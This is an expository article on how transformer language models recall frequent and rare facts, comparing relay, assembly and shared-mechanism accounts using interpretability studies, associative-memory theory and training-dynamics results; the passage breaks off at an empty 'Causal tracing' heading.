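# How transformers recall rare and frequent facts: dedicated relay components or assembly from general context

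## Facts, frequency and the two proposed mechanisms

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. After training on a large body of text, it can recall facts, at least in the practical sense that it continues "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris", although the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Models answer questions about often-mentioned facts far more reliably than questions about rarely mentioned ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall by OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public.

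What happens inside the network in the two cases is much less clear. One hypothesis is that the model recalls frequent and rare facts through different mechanisms. In this account, specialised components in the late layers pass the answer to the output when a fact is frequent. Rare facts have no such components, so the model reaches an answer by adding up broad cues about the topic and the form of the sentence. No single study establishes this hypothesis, and either part could be true without the other.

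### Facts and prompts

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the widely used PopQA set of 14,000 questions, uses the same definition. This definition leaves out most of what people mean by knowledge, but it lets researchers count facts.

To test whether a model recalls a fact, researchers write the subject and relation as an unfinished sentence and check how the model continues it. Models that haven't been trained to answer questions handle this format better than a direct question, so Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, turn "What TV network does Funny or Die Presents air on?" into "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network". The format also helps researchers study the model's internals, because the answer has to come directly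 after the prompt's last word.

### From prompt to prediction

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the", for which the correct continuation is "trumpet".

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume that these four words make four tokens. Each token has a learned vector, its embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it.

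The transformer then applies its layers in order, and each layer has two parts. The first part is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head at position $i$ adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the residual stream there, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the weights $a_{ij}$ settle which positions the head draws from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ settles what it copies from them. The sum stops at $i$ because a position receives nothing from later ones. At "Davis", the last subject position, the model therefore has the whole name but no trace of "plays". Only the final position, "the", has access to the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the model makes its prediction there.

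The second part of a layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to get neuron activations $n_u$, and adds $\sum_u n_u w_u$ back to the stream, where $w_u$ is neuron $u$'s fixed output vector. Many researchers treat the MLP as a lookup table, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the residual stream, and its output vector is the value that the match retrieves. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this interpretation in detail.

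*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which the name "Michael Jordan" is split into two tokens. MLPs first combine the tokens into a representation of the person, then use it to retrieve associations stored in the weights, such as "plays basketball". An attention head then moves the result to the final position. For Miles Davis, MLPs would similarly retrieve "trumpet" at "Davis", and an attention head would move it to "the". How closely real models follow this process is an empirical question.

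After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The same matrix can be applied to the residual stream at any earlier layer, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) explains, so a researcher can watch "trumpet" rise in the ranking from layer to layer.

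The final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logit for "trumpet" is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}(\text{trumpet}) = x_{\text{emb}}\cdot w + \sum_{\text{heads}} h\cdot w + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m\cdot w$$

Here $w$ is the unembedding matrix's column for "trumpet", $x_{\text{emb}}$ is the last token's embedding, and $h$ and $m$ are the vectors that each head and each MLP adds at the final position. Ferrando and colleagues give the general form of this decomposition. With it, a researcher can say that one head contributed 3 points to the logit and another 0.2. Most claims about which components matter start from a similar sum.

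Models rescale the residual stream before using it, so the split is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant. The sum also includes only direct contributions. An MLP at the "Davis" position adds nothing directly to the logits at "the", but the model may fail to produce the answer without it, because a later head copies what the MLP wrote. To detect such indirect effects, researchers intervene on the running model. They ablate a component (remove its output or replace it with an uninformative value), restore single internal states after damaging the input (causal tracing), or block attention between chosen positions (attention knockout).

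### Features and sparse dictionaries

Heads and neurons are units of the architecture, and they need not correspond to concepts a person would recognise. One neuron may respond to jazz, a programming keyword and Portuguese. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents many more things than it has dimensions by spreading them over overlapping directions. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that represent something, such as "jazz musician" or "the next word is an instrument".

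A sparse dictionary is the standard tool for finding them. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a short sum,

$$x \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k ,$$

in which the $d_k$ are learned directions and nearly all of the coefficients $f_k$ are zero on any given token. In its commonest form, the sparse autoencoder, an encoder computes the coefficients as $f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, with $\sigma$ a function that sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the two pressures in training: one term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the other penalises having many features active at once. The dictionary has far more entries than the activation has dimensions. It must, if superposition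 is real, since otherwise there would be no room for all the features.

The entries may not be the units the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls them only candidate feature directions, and the same caution applies when a study claims to have found "the feature for" some fact.

A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates an MLP, taking the MLP's input and producing its output through a sparse set of features. The type of transcoder affects what looks like a relay. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a signal that persists through ten layers can show up as ten features, each apparently passing it to the next. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature from an early layer contribute directly to the MLP outputs of later layers, so the same signal can appear as a single feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) presents this as a way to tell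 new features from features carried forward. A chain of late "relay features" in a layer-by-layer analysis may therefore be partly an artifact of using separate transcoders.

Some transcoder features, however, correspond to single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) matched features to individual neurons in nine transcoders and found that, in the late layers, around 40% or more of the features in its circuit diagrams were single neurons. So "a late component" can mean a head, a neuron or a feature, and the last two often overlap.

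### Counting how often a fact occurs

Researchers measure a fact's frequency by counting how often its subject and object occur together in the training text. This is a proxy for how often the text states the fact, which is impractical to count at scale because the same fact can be worded in so many ways.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted relevant documents using entity linking, software that matches each mention of a name to an entry in a database. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Many of these documents don't say where Dante was born. When the team read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% held something relevant, and about 40% were irrelevant.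 Counting both entities together is still more informative than counting one alone, because for questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of the entities no longer correlated with accuracy.

Co-occurrence counts also depend on whether names are counted together within whole documents or within training sequences. Training splits long documents into sequences of fixed length, so two names at opposite ends of a document may never reach the model together. Merullo and colleagues therefore count within training sequences. This made little difference in OLMo, where their counts plotted against whole-document counts fall on a line with a slope of 0.94.

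Ambiguous names distort frequency counts more. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. Gottesman and colleagues annotated all of English Wikipedia with entity identifiers, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained small models on the result. As searches retrieved more passages, precision stayed at or above 97% for identifiers, but fell to 84% for standard names and to 27% for all known aliases when capitalization was ignored. A study that counts by string matching may therefore put some facts in the wrong frequency group.

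Outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in the training text of most commercial models, because that text is secret. Researchers usually use popularity as a substitute. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, on the grounds that they are easy to obtain and that linking entities across billions of tokens takes a lot of computation or gives noisy results. EntityQuestions, another question set, uses the number of Wikipedia hyperlinks to an entity.

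Page views measure what people look up, which can differ from what they write about. They are also counted per subject, so every fact about Miles Davis gets the same score, even though his instrument must appear in print far more often than his father's profession. In Gottesman and colleagues' comparison on PopQA, subject–answer co-occurrence tracked accuracy better than page views or either entity's own count did.

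Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views for 2,000 entities with the number of times each is mentioned in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text. The rank correlation averaged about 0.76 over all the entities, but about 0.41 among the popular ones and about 0.10 among the rare ones. Some of that drop comes from the sampling. The sample consists of the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, with the middle left out, which raises the overall correlation, while the narrow range within each half lowers the other two. Even so, 0.10 is very low. Page views are good enough to separate famous entities from obscure ones, but close to useless for ranking the obscure ones. That is tolerable for a study that compares the top and bottom fifths, but a serious problem for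 one that tries to trace how a mechanism changes as facts get rarer.

### Three accounts that could fail

The proposal for frequent facts combines two properties that need separate evidence. A relay component passes an already recovered answer towards the prediction. A dedicated component serves one fact, one entity or a small family of facts, so removing it harms little else. The attention head in the Michael Jordan example is a relay, but if it also carries the sport of every other athlete, it is not dedicated, and finding it would not support the hypothesis.

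The dedicated relay account predicts that, for a frequent fact, a few late components account for most of the effect on the answer, and that removing them makes the model fail on that fact but not on others with the same relation. For example, a model without the components behind "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" should still complete "Cat Stevens plays the" with "guitar". If it fails on both, the components serve the relation or the answer type, and the account is wrong about them. The account also requires that rare facts lack such components. If rare facts have them too, the account may still describe recall correctly, but the mechanism doesn't depend on frequency.

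The assembly account concerns rare facts. Suppose the subject is an obscure jazz musician. A feature for jazz raises the logits of "trumpet", "saxophone" and "piano", a feature for musical instruments lowers the logits of everything that is not an instrument, and the phrase "plays the" has a small effect of its own. No single effect determines the answer, but their sum gives one token the highest logit. The account predicts many small contributions spread over the later layers, from components that are also active for many other facts. Ablating any one of them should slightly weaken recall of this fact and of many others. It would be evidence against the account if a rare fact depended on two or three late components, or if the contributions came from features that fire only for this subject.

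One difficulty for the assembly account is that general cues are the same for every obscure jazz musician, so by themselves they should produce the same instrument for all of them. That would be a good guess rather than recall. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found many such guesses. Models inferred nationality from the look of a name and tended to answer "red" when asked for a colour. For the relation "country", accuracy was high and showed no trend with popularity. If assembly is to explain the recall of rare facts, something specific to the subject must also influence the answer, and a fair test needs facts whose correct answer is not the typical one.

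In the third account, a single mechanism recalls both frequent and rare facts, using the same components, and frequent subjects produce a stronger signal in them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a shared mechanism in a toy model, a one-layer transformer that memorises random pairings of subjects and attributes. Each subject's embedding learns to store all the fact-specific information as a blend of the subject's attributes. One small MLP, shared by all facts and conditioned on the relation, then selects the requested attribute. The result shows that this arrangement is possible, but not that large models use it.

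On this account, the same components should matter for both kinds of fact, with smaller effects for the rare ones, and ablating them should harm recall of both. Its most distinctive prediction is that strengthening the internal signal from a rare subject should make the pattern of contributions more like that of a frequent one. This should not happen if rare facts have no relay for the signal to feed into.

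Behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish between the two accounts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. It reports that Gemini-3-Pro has encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, while the gap in direct recall is far larger. Either a weak signal into a shared mechanism or a missing relay would produce that result.

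### A measure of concentration

"A few components" and "many small contributions" need a number. Suppose that a study measures the effect of each component on the answer and rescales the effects into shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$ that sum to 1. The effective number of components is then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their squares sum to 0.66, and the effective number of components is 1/0.66, or about 1.5. Ten shares of 0.1 give 10. These numbers are invented, as are all the others below. Dedicated relay predicts a low number for frequent facts, and assembly predicts a high number for rare facts.

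Some components suppress the right answer, and researchers must report whether they drop these negative effects or use their absolute values. The effective number also depends on how finely the analysis divides the model. If a dictionary splits the component with the 0.8 share into four features of 0.2 each, the effective number rises from 1.5 to about 5.6, even though the model hasn't changed. Values are comparable only if they come from the same dictionary or the same set of heads and neurons.

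A single shared mechanism can also look like two separate ones. Suppose all facts share one relay, and ten background components each add 0.2 to the right answer's logit whatever the subject. For a frequent fact, the relay adds 8, so the total is 10, the relay's share is 0.8, and the effective number of components is about 1.6. For a rare fact, the same relay receives a weak input and adds only 0.5, so the total is 2.5, the relay's share is 0.2, and the effective number is about 9.6. By these measures, the frequent fact appears to use a dedicated relay and the rare one appears to be assembled from general context, although the circuitry is identical and only the strength of one input has changed. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to ablate the relay and check which other facts the model recalls less well, or strengthen the weak input and check whether the relay adds more to the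 logit.

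## How training frequency affects storage and access

A model can fail to recall a rare fact because training left too little of it in the weights, or because the fact is stored but hard to retrieve with a short question. How often each happens depends on the size of the model.

### The size of the effect

Two studies from 2022 made the frequency effect widely known. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models of that time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 15% correctly, a 20-billion-parameter one 16%, and the strongest GPT-3 model in the study 19%.

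OLMo's public training text and saved checkpoints allow a more direct measurement. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, the logarithm of frequency correlated only weakly with the probability of correct recall. The correlation was 0.95 by 30,000 steps (about 125 billion tokens). The 0.93 given earlier is for 400,000 steps (1.7 trillion tokens).

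These correlations pool all 12 languages, which probably inflates them. OLMo learned mostly from English, so a fact stated in Arabic is both rarer and harder to recall for reasons unrelated to the fact itself. The upward trend also appears within single languages, but frequency predicts recall of any one fact much less reliably than a correlation of 0.93 would imply. For English, the best simple rule predicts success whenever subject and object share at least 108 documents, and it is right for 82% of the facts. But OLMo recalls roughly 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would be almost as accurate.

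Counting a fact's occurrences separately in each language can also make it look rarer than it is in the training data as a whole. In Catalan, OLMo recalled 384 facts that fell below the best frequency threshold for that language. The study attributes such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common.

English accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and then hardly rose, although the model went on to process eight times as much text. This plateau suggests that a fact's frequency relative to its competitors matters more than its raw count. If recall only required a certain number of exposures, accuracy should have kept rising as rarer facts reached that number. The evidence is weak, since the model may fail on the remaining facts for other reasons, such as awkward prompts.

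Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of frequency and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex database, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service that one of the researchers co-founded checked whether the references were real and accurate, and human reviewers agreed with it on 94% of ratings. Another model judged relevance. For 16 models that use all their parameters on every token, the team fitted

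$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, $\gamma$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit explains 60% of the variance. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%. By these coefficients, a tenfold larger model makes up for a roughly 1,600-fold drop in topic frequency, since $10^{1.48/0.46} \approx 1{,}600$.

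The number of works on a topic is a crude measure of how often a fact appears in training, because a bigger topic mostly contains more facts, not more repetitions of the same fact. A request for ten references is also harder to satisfy on a topic with 32 papers, because there are few correct answers. Comparing the citation counts of the references that models got right avoids some of these problems. Llama 3.1 8B's correct references had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model recalls more of the less-cited literature, as one would expect if larger models need fewer repetitions of a fact to recall it.

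Even a very large model can score much lower on a rare topic than on a common one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Those two topics exaggerate the trend for this model, since the rank correlation between its scores and topic frequency across all 24 topics was only 0.02.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

None of these measurements can distinguish a fact the model hasn't stored from one it has stored but can't access. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses two kinds of test to distinguish them, with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

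In the encoding test, the model receives the original Wikipedia text up to just before the answer, about 116 words on average, and has to continue it. In a variant, a direct question replaces the last sentence. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers are right on either task.

In the recall test, the model gets four short questions without the passage. Two ask for the object, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask for the subject, such as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. To pass, the model has to answer each question correctly more than half the time. The researchers run this test with and without thinking, which here means generating intermediate text before the answer.

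For Gemini-3-Pro, the results for the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages were as follows.

| | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

Thinking helps rare facts most, adding 20.1 points against 11.3 for popular ones.

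It's a little odd that thinking helps, since these questions need no chain of deductions. Answers became more consistent with thinking, which counts against the idea that it helped partly by luck, through more varied answers giving more chances to hit the right one. In the models optimised for thinking, thinking also recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of those that were not encoded. The study concludes that thinking mainly helps the model retrieve what it has already stored. Plausibly, writing down related facts first gives the model a longer and more specific prompt, closer to the passage in the encoding test.

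Storage limits what smaller models can recall. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded and could not answer fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Much of the research on internal mechanisms uses models in this range, so a study that compares rare and frequent facts in such a model has to check that the model can produce the rare ones. Otherwise, it may be comparing recalled facts with facts the model never stored.

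The recall test is also stricter than the encoding test. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Facts on which the model barely succeeds will tend to pass the encoding test and fail the recall test, which may account for part of the 21-point gap.

A fact counted as "encoded" may only be memorised. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowledge from memorisation. A model that can reproduce one particular sentence about Paris has memorised the sentence, but knowledge of the fact has to carry over to other wordings and contexts. The encoding test uses Wikipedia's own wording, so a model could pass it on a rare fact by reproducing a memorised passage, even if its weights contain no usable link from the subject's name to the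 answer. The model would then fail the short question because that link is missing, and strengthening the signal from the subject wouldn't help.

### Frequency in an associative memory

An associative memory is a simple model of how a fact can be present in the weights and still lose to other facts. In its linear form, it is a single matrix that turns the vector for a subject into the vector for an answer. Suppose subject $i$ has the vector $e_i$, of length 1, and its answer has the vector $u_i$. The outer product $u_i e_i^\top$ is a matrix that turns $e_i$ into $u_i$. To store many facts, one adds up their outer products, each with a weight $w_i$:

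$$W = \sum_i w_i\, u_i e_i^\top.$$

Applying this matrix to the vector for subject $q$ gives

$$W e_q = w_q u_q + \sum_{i \neq q} w_i\,(e_i \cdot e_q)\, u_i .$$

The first term is the right answer with strength $w_q$. The sum is interference from other facts, each contributing in proportion to its weight and to the overlap between its subject vector and $e_q$.

Early in training, the weights should be larger for more frequent facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that one step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces this sum with equal weights if every fact counts equally in the loss. If a fact makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the training examples, its term in the loss has weight $p_i$, and the same step gives $w_i$ proportional to $p_i$. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah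 and Kathrotia, 2026) states that, in language models generally, the expected gradient from a fact is proportional to its probability in the training text.

Suppose that the answer vectors are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and don't overlap, so each answer's score depends only on its own fact. Suppose also that the subject vectors are random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and that the fact at frequency rank $k$ has weight $1/k$. Two subject vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$, positive or negative. The most common fact has weight 1, so a query for any other fact typically gives the most common fact's answer a score of about ±0.032. The right answer for the fact at rank 30 scores only about 0.033. Beyond about that rank, the most common fact's answer can outscore the right one.

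Half the time the overlap is negative and the common fact does not interfere, but other common facts also interfere. If all the answers are different, the chance that the right one gets the highest score is roughly as follows.

| Frequency rank | Strength of the right answer | Chance of correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 0.033 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 31% |
| 300 | 0.0033 | under 2% |

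Every fact in this example uses the same matrix in the same way, but recall falls from near certainty to near zero for rarer facts. A steep frequency effect is therefore not by itself evidence for two mechanisms.

The example also shows the difference between storage and access, because the fact at rank 300 is in the matrix but its answer almost never comes first. If the choice were restricted to the answers of a few equally rare facts, the model would pick the right one nearly every time. Each competitor has a weight of about 0.0033 and a typical overlap of 0.032, so it would interfere with a strength of about 0.0001, far below the right answer's 0.0033. Context that rules out the common answers should have a similar effect. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports this pattern, though other mechanisms could also produce it.

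More dimensions reduce the overlap: with 10,000, the typical overlap is 0.01, and the most common fact starts to interfere with recall at about rank 100 instead of 30. Smith and colleagues use the same reasoning to motivate their formula, in which a model recalls a concept when its signal exceeds an interference floor of about $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$, where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of dimensions available for facts. They say their data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others. Some of their smallest models' errors look like intrusion by a common fact. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same famous book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years, but a model that had learned nothing else about the subject would do the same.

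The example's weakness is its choice of weights. If a thousand facts all have weight 1, the largest intrusion on a typical subject is only about 0.1, and the matrix recalls every fact. So the rare facts fail because their weights are small, even though the matrix is far from full. Real training can even out the weights, because the usual loss produces smaller updates for a fact once the model predicts it confidently, so rarer facts can catch up. However, Badhe and colleagues describe how updates from common material tend to overwrite the sparse updates from rare facts. Weights of 1/rank are a reasonable approximation for early training but may not fit a finished model well.

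*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, by Cabannes and colleagues (2024), studied how the error rate of such a memory depends on model size and the amount of data, according to *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models. Nichani and colleagues build on that setting and prove that, with random vectors and equal weights, a $d \times d$ matrix can store a number of facts proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Vectors that don't overlap would allow only $d$ facts. The proof requires every subject to have a different answer, but real facts often share answers, which in the linear case can reduce the capacity to as little as $d$.

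An MLP can better suppress interference from other facts. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, the MLP in effect raises each overlap to a power $k$. With $k = 2$, the typical overlap in the example drops from 0.032 to 0.001, so the most common fact could disrupt recall only of facts ranked about 1,000th or lower in frequency. But the required width grows roughly as $d^k$. For 1,000 dimensions and $k = 2$, that is about a million neurons, far more than the few thousand in a typical MLP at that dimension.

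They also study a complete one-layer transformer that must pick out a subject and a relation from a sequence full of irrelevant tokens and then produce the answer. They prove that it can reach perfect accuracy if either the attention or the MLP has enough parameters to store all the facts. The theory therefore allows facts to be stored in either place and gives no reason to expect frequent facts in one and rare facts in the other.

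### What models learn first

Nichani and colleagues analyze training in a single simplified attention head and show that the model learns the relation before the facts. They prove that it passes through a stage they call "hallucination", in which its predictions depend only on the relation. Asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage would give each capital a probability proportional to how often that capital is the answer.

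This also makes sense as a frequency effect, because the relation is a far more frequent cue than any subject. Every question about a capital strengthens the link between the word "capital" and the names of capitals, while only questions about France strengthen the link between France and Paris. Trained models still guess from the relation alone when they don't know the subject.

Zucchet and colleagues observed the same order in a more realistic setting. They trained an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, in which each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. For each person, they held back some sentence templates and tested the model on those, so memorised sentences couldn't help. They found three phases:

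1. The model quickly learns the overall distribution of each attribute, such as how common each birthplace is.
2. Performance then stops improving, at exactly the level of an ideal model that knows the distributions and nothing about any individual. This plateau lasts almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. The model starts to learn which attributes belong to whom.

To find out what changes inside the model during the plateau, the researchers trained new models from scratch while forcing them to use attention patterns saved from different stages of an earlier run. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention at that stage goes to the words that indicate the type of attribute rather than to the name. During the plateau, the position that predicts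 the attribute attended steadily more to the name. Learning was apparently held up because the route from the name to the answer had not yet formed. Until it exists, the training signal from a wrong answer doesn't reach the name efficiently.

Uneven frequency had two opposite effects on learning speed. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau became shorter, because its length depends on the most frequent individuals. Learning after the plateau became slower, because the rarest individuals limit the overall rate. With large populations or short training runs, the model learned more overall from uneven data than from even data. Adjusting the distribution during training, to shorten the plateau without neglecting rare individuals later, worked better still.

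These results fit a shared route better than separate ones. If each frequent person had a separate route, extra training on a few people should do little for the rest. But the evidence is indirect. Frequent individuals alone could end the plateau in the average score, and the experiment didn't compare the components used to recall facts about frequent and rare people. Studies of circuits for synthetic facts shown at different frequencies do make that comparison.

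Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their model started to learn about individuals, it began making overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. An associative memory would behave similarly, because an unfamiliar name overlaps slightly with many stored names and so always retrieves something. When the researchers then trained the model on new people, the associations already in its MLPs deteriorated quickly. Rare facts may deteriorate more mildly in ordinary training, because updates for other facts change the same weights between their appearances.

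### Facts stored in the embeddings

The associative memory with fixed random vectors stores facts in its matrix and uses the subject vectors only as labels. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, the learned embeddings hold the facts, and the MLP only selects from them. They call this arrangement geometric.

An embedding dimension of $6R\log N + 1$ is provably enough for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, with an MLP whose width also grows only with $R \log N$. This construction uses about as many parameters in total as the associative memory, but most of the information has moved into the embedding table, which has a row for every subject anyway.

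Ordinary training can lead a transformer to store facts in its subject embeddings. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer transformer memorised every fact at an embedding dimension of 128. When the researchers froze the subject embeddings at random values, it needed a dimension of 512. They then wrote a new set of random facts into the subject embeddings and left the MLP unchanged. The model recalled a substantial share of the new facts without retraining, which would be impossible if the MLP had stored the old facts one by one.

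The two accounts predict different mistakes. In a frequency-weighted associative memory, the wrong answer tends to come from a common fact about another subject. In the geometric account, a model that is too small should confuse a subject's own attributes with each other, for instance by giving someone's employer when asked for their birthplace. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the embeddings too small for the number of facts, 78–84% of the errors were of this second kind, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At matched accuracy, the share was 39% in models with frozen embeddings and 84% in models with trained ones. The researchers leave pretrained models to future work, but one could test them by checking whether errors on rare facts come from other subjects or from the same one.

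Their theory also leaves out frequency, but frequency could enter through the subject embeddings. In the toy model, a subject's embedding changes mainly when that subject appears in training, so a rare subject's embedding might hold only a faint or incomplete blend of its attributes. Every subject helps train the MLP, so it should work equally well for all of them. This would closely match the third account, with a shared selector and a weaker input for rare facts. It also fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that linear representations of a relation appear only once subjects and objects have co-occurred often enough.

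In real models, a rare name is usually split into several tokens that also appear in other names. The subject therefore has no embedding row of its own, and the early layers have to build its vector from those shared tokens, which would be another source of interference between subjects.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the predicted structure in five pretrained models. For each relation, they trained a linear map, called a probe, from the residual stream at the last subject position to the unembedding vector of the answer. On a standard benchmark, using only facts the models knew, the probe's first choice was right 53–55% of the time at the best layer, about three quarters of the way through the models. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 14–18% of the time. Attributes are thus partly readable from the subject's vector before the model makes its prediction. Probes can't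 show that the model uses this information, and these results don't distinguish between frequent and rare subjects.

### Component roles during OLMo's training

The theories describe idealised networks, but in *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied a real model, OLMo-7B. They followed its components through 40 snapshots from the first 200,000 training steps, plus the finished model. They used 160 facts from ten relations, most of them well known, such as the capital of Canada or the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. For every token, they traced contributions backwards from the output and kept the attention heads and MLPs whose contributions exceeded a threshold.

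They then sorted the components by how widely they contribute. A general component is active across all kinds of tokens, a relation-answer component for the answers of one relation, and an answer-specific component only for the answer to an individual fact. A small fourth class covers entity names. The number of active heads, out of 1,024, rose as follows between the first snapshot and the end of training.

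| Role of attention head | First snapshot | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The model thus starts with mostly general heads and adds specialised ones later, much as the small models learned distributions before individuals. OLMo ranked the right answer first for 80% of the facts about locations by 25,000 steps, but took until 70,000 steps to reach 80% for facts whose answer is a person's name. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names take longer because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to tell apart.

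The 99 answer-specific heads look like candidates for dedicated components, but they often lost their role during training. The facts are mostly famous, so they should have such components under the dedicated relay account. From one snapshot to the next, an answer-specific head had a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of becoming inactive, while a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role. Only about a fifth of the answer-specific heads found in either the last snapshot or the finished model appeared in both. That figure alone would not be surprising, because more than two thirds of the training took place between those two points. The turnover between neighbouring snapshots is harder to reconcile with heads that each serve a particular fact.

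The definition of the role may explain much of this turnover. Each relation in the set has 12 to 20 facts, and a head becomes a relation-answer head if its average activity over them exceeds 0.1. With 17 facts that have single-token answers, two hits are enough, since 2/17 is about 0.12. An answer-specific head is therefore usually one that crossed the threshold for a single fact. A head whose activity stays near the threshold for many facts would count as answer-specific at one snapshot and not at the next, without ever having been dedicated to anything. Ablating these heads would show whether the model loses only the one fact, but the study measured contributions without removing components.

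The MLPs changed much less. All 32 were active throughout, and most stayed general, although some took on relation-answer roles around the time accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that they set a much higher threshold for MLPs, 0.9 instead of 0.1, and that large units tend to look general. The analysis would miss a few neurons that serve one fact among the thousands in each MLP.

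## The usual route from subject to answer

In the GPT-style models that researchers have studied most, factual recall usually follows one route. MLPs at the subject's last token add information about the subject to the residual stream, and attention heads in later layers then carry the requested part to the final position. A special mechanism for frequent or rare facts would either add to this route or depart from it. Most of the evidence for the route comes from causal tracing and attention knockout.

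### Causal tracing

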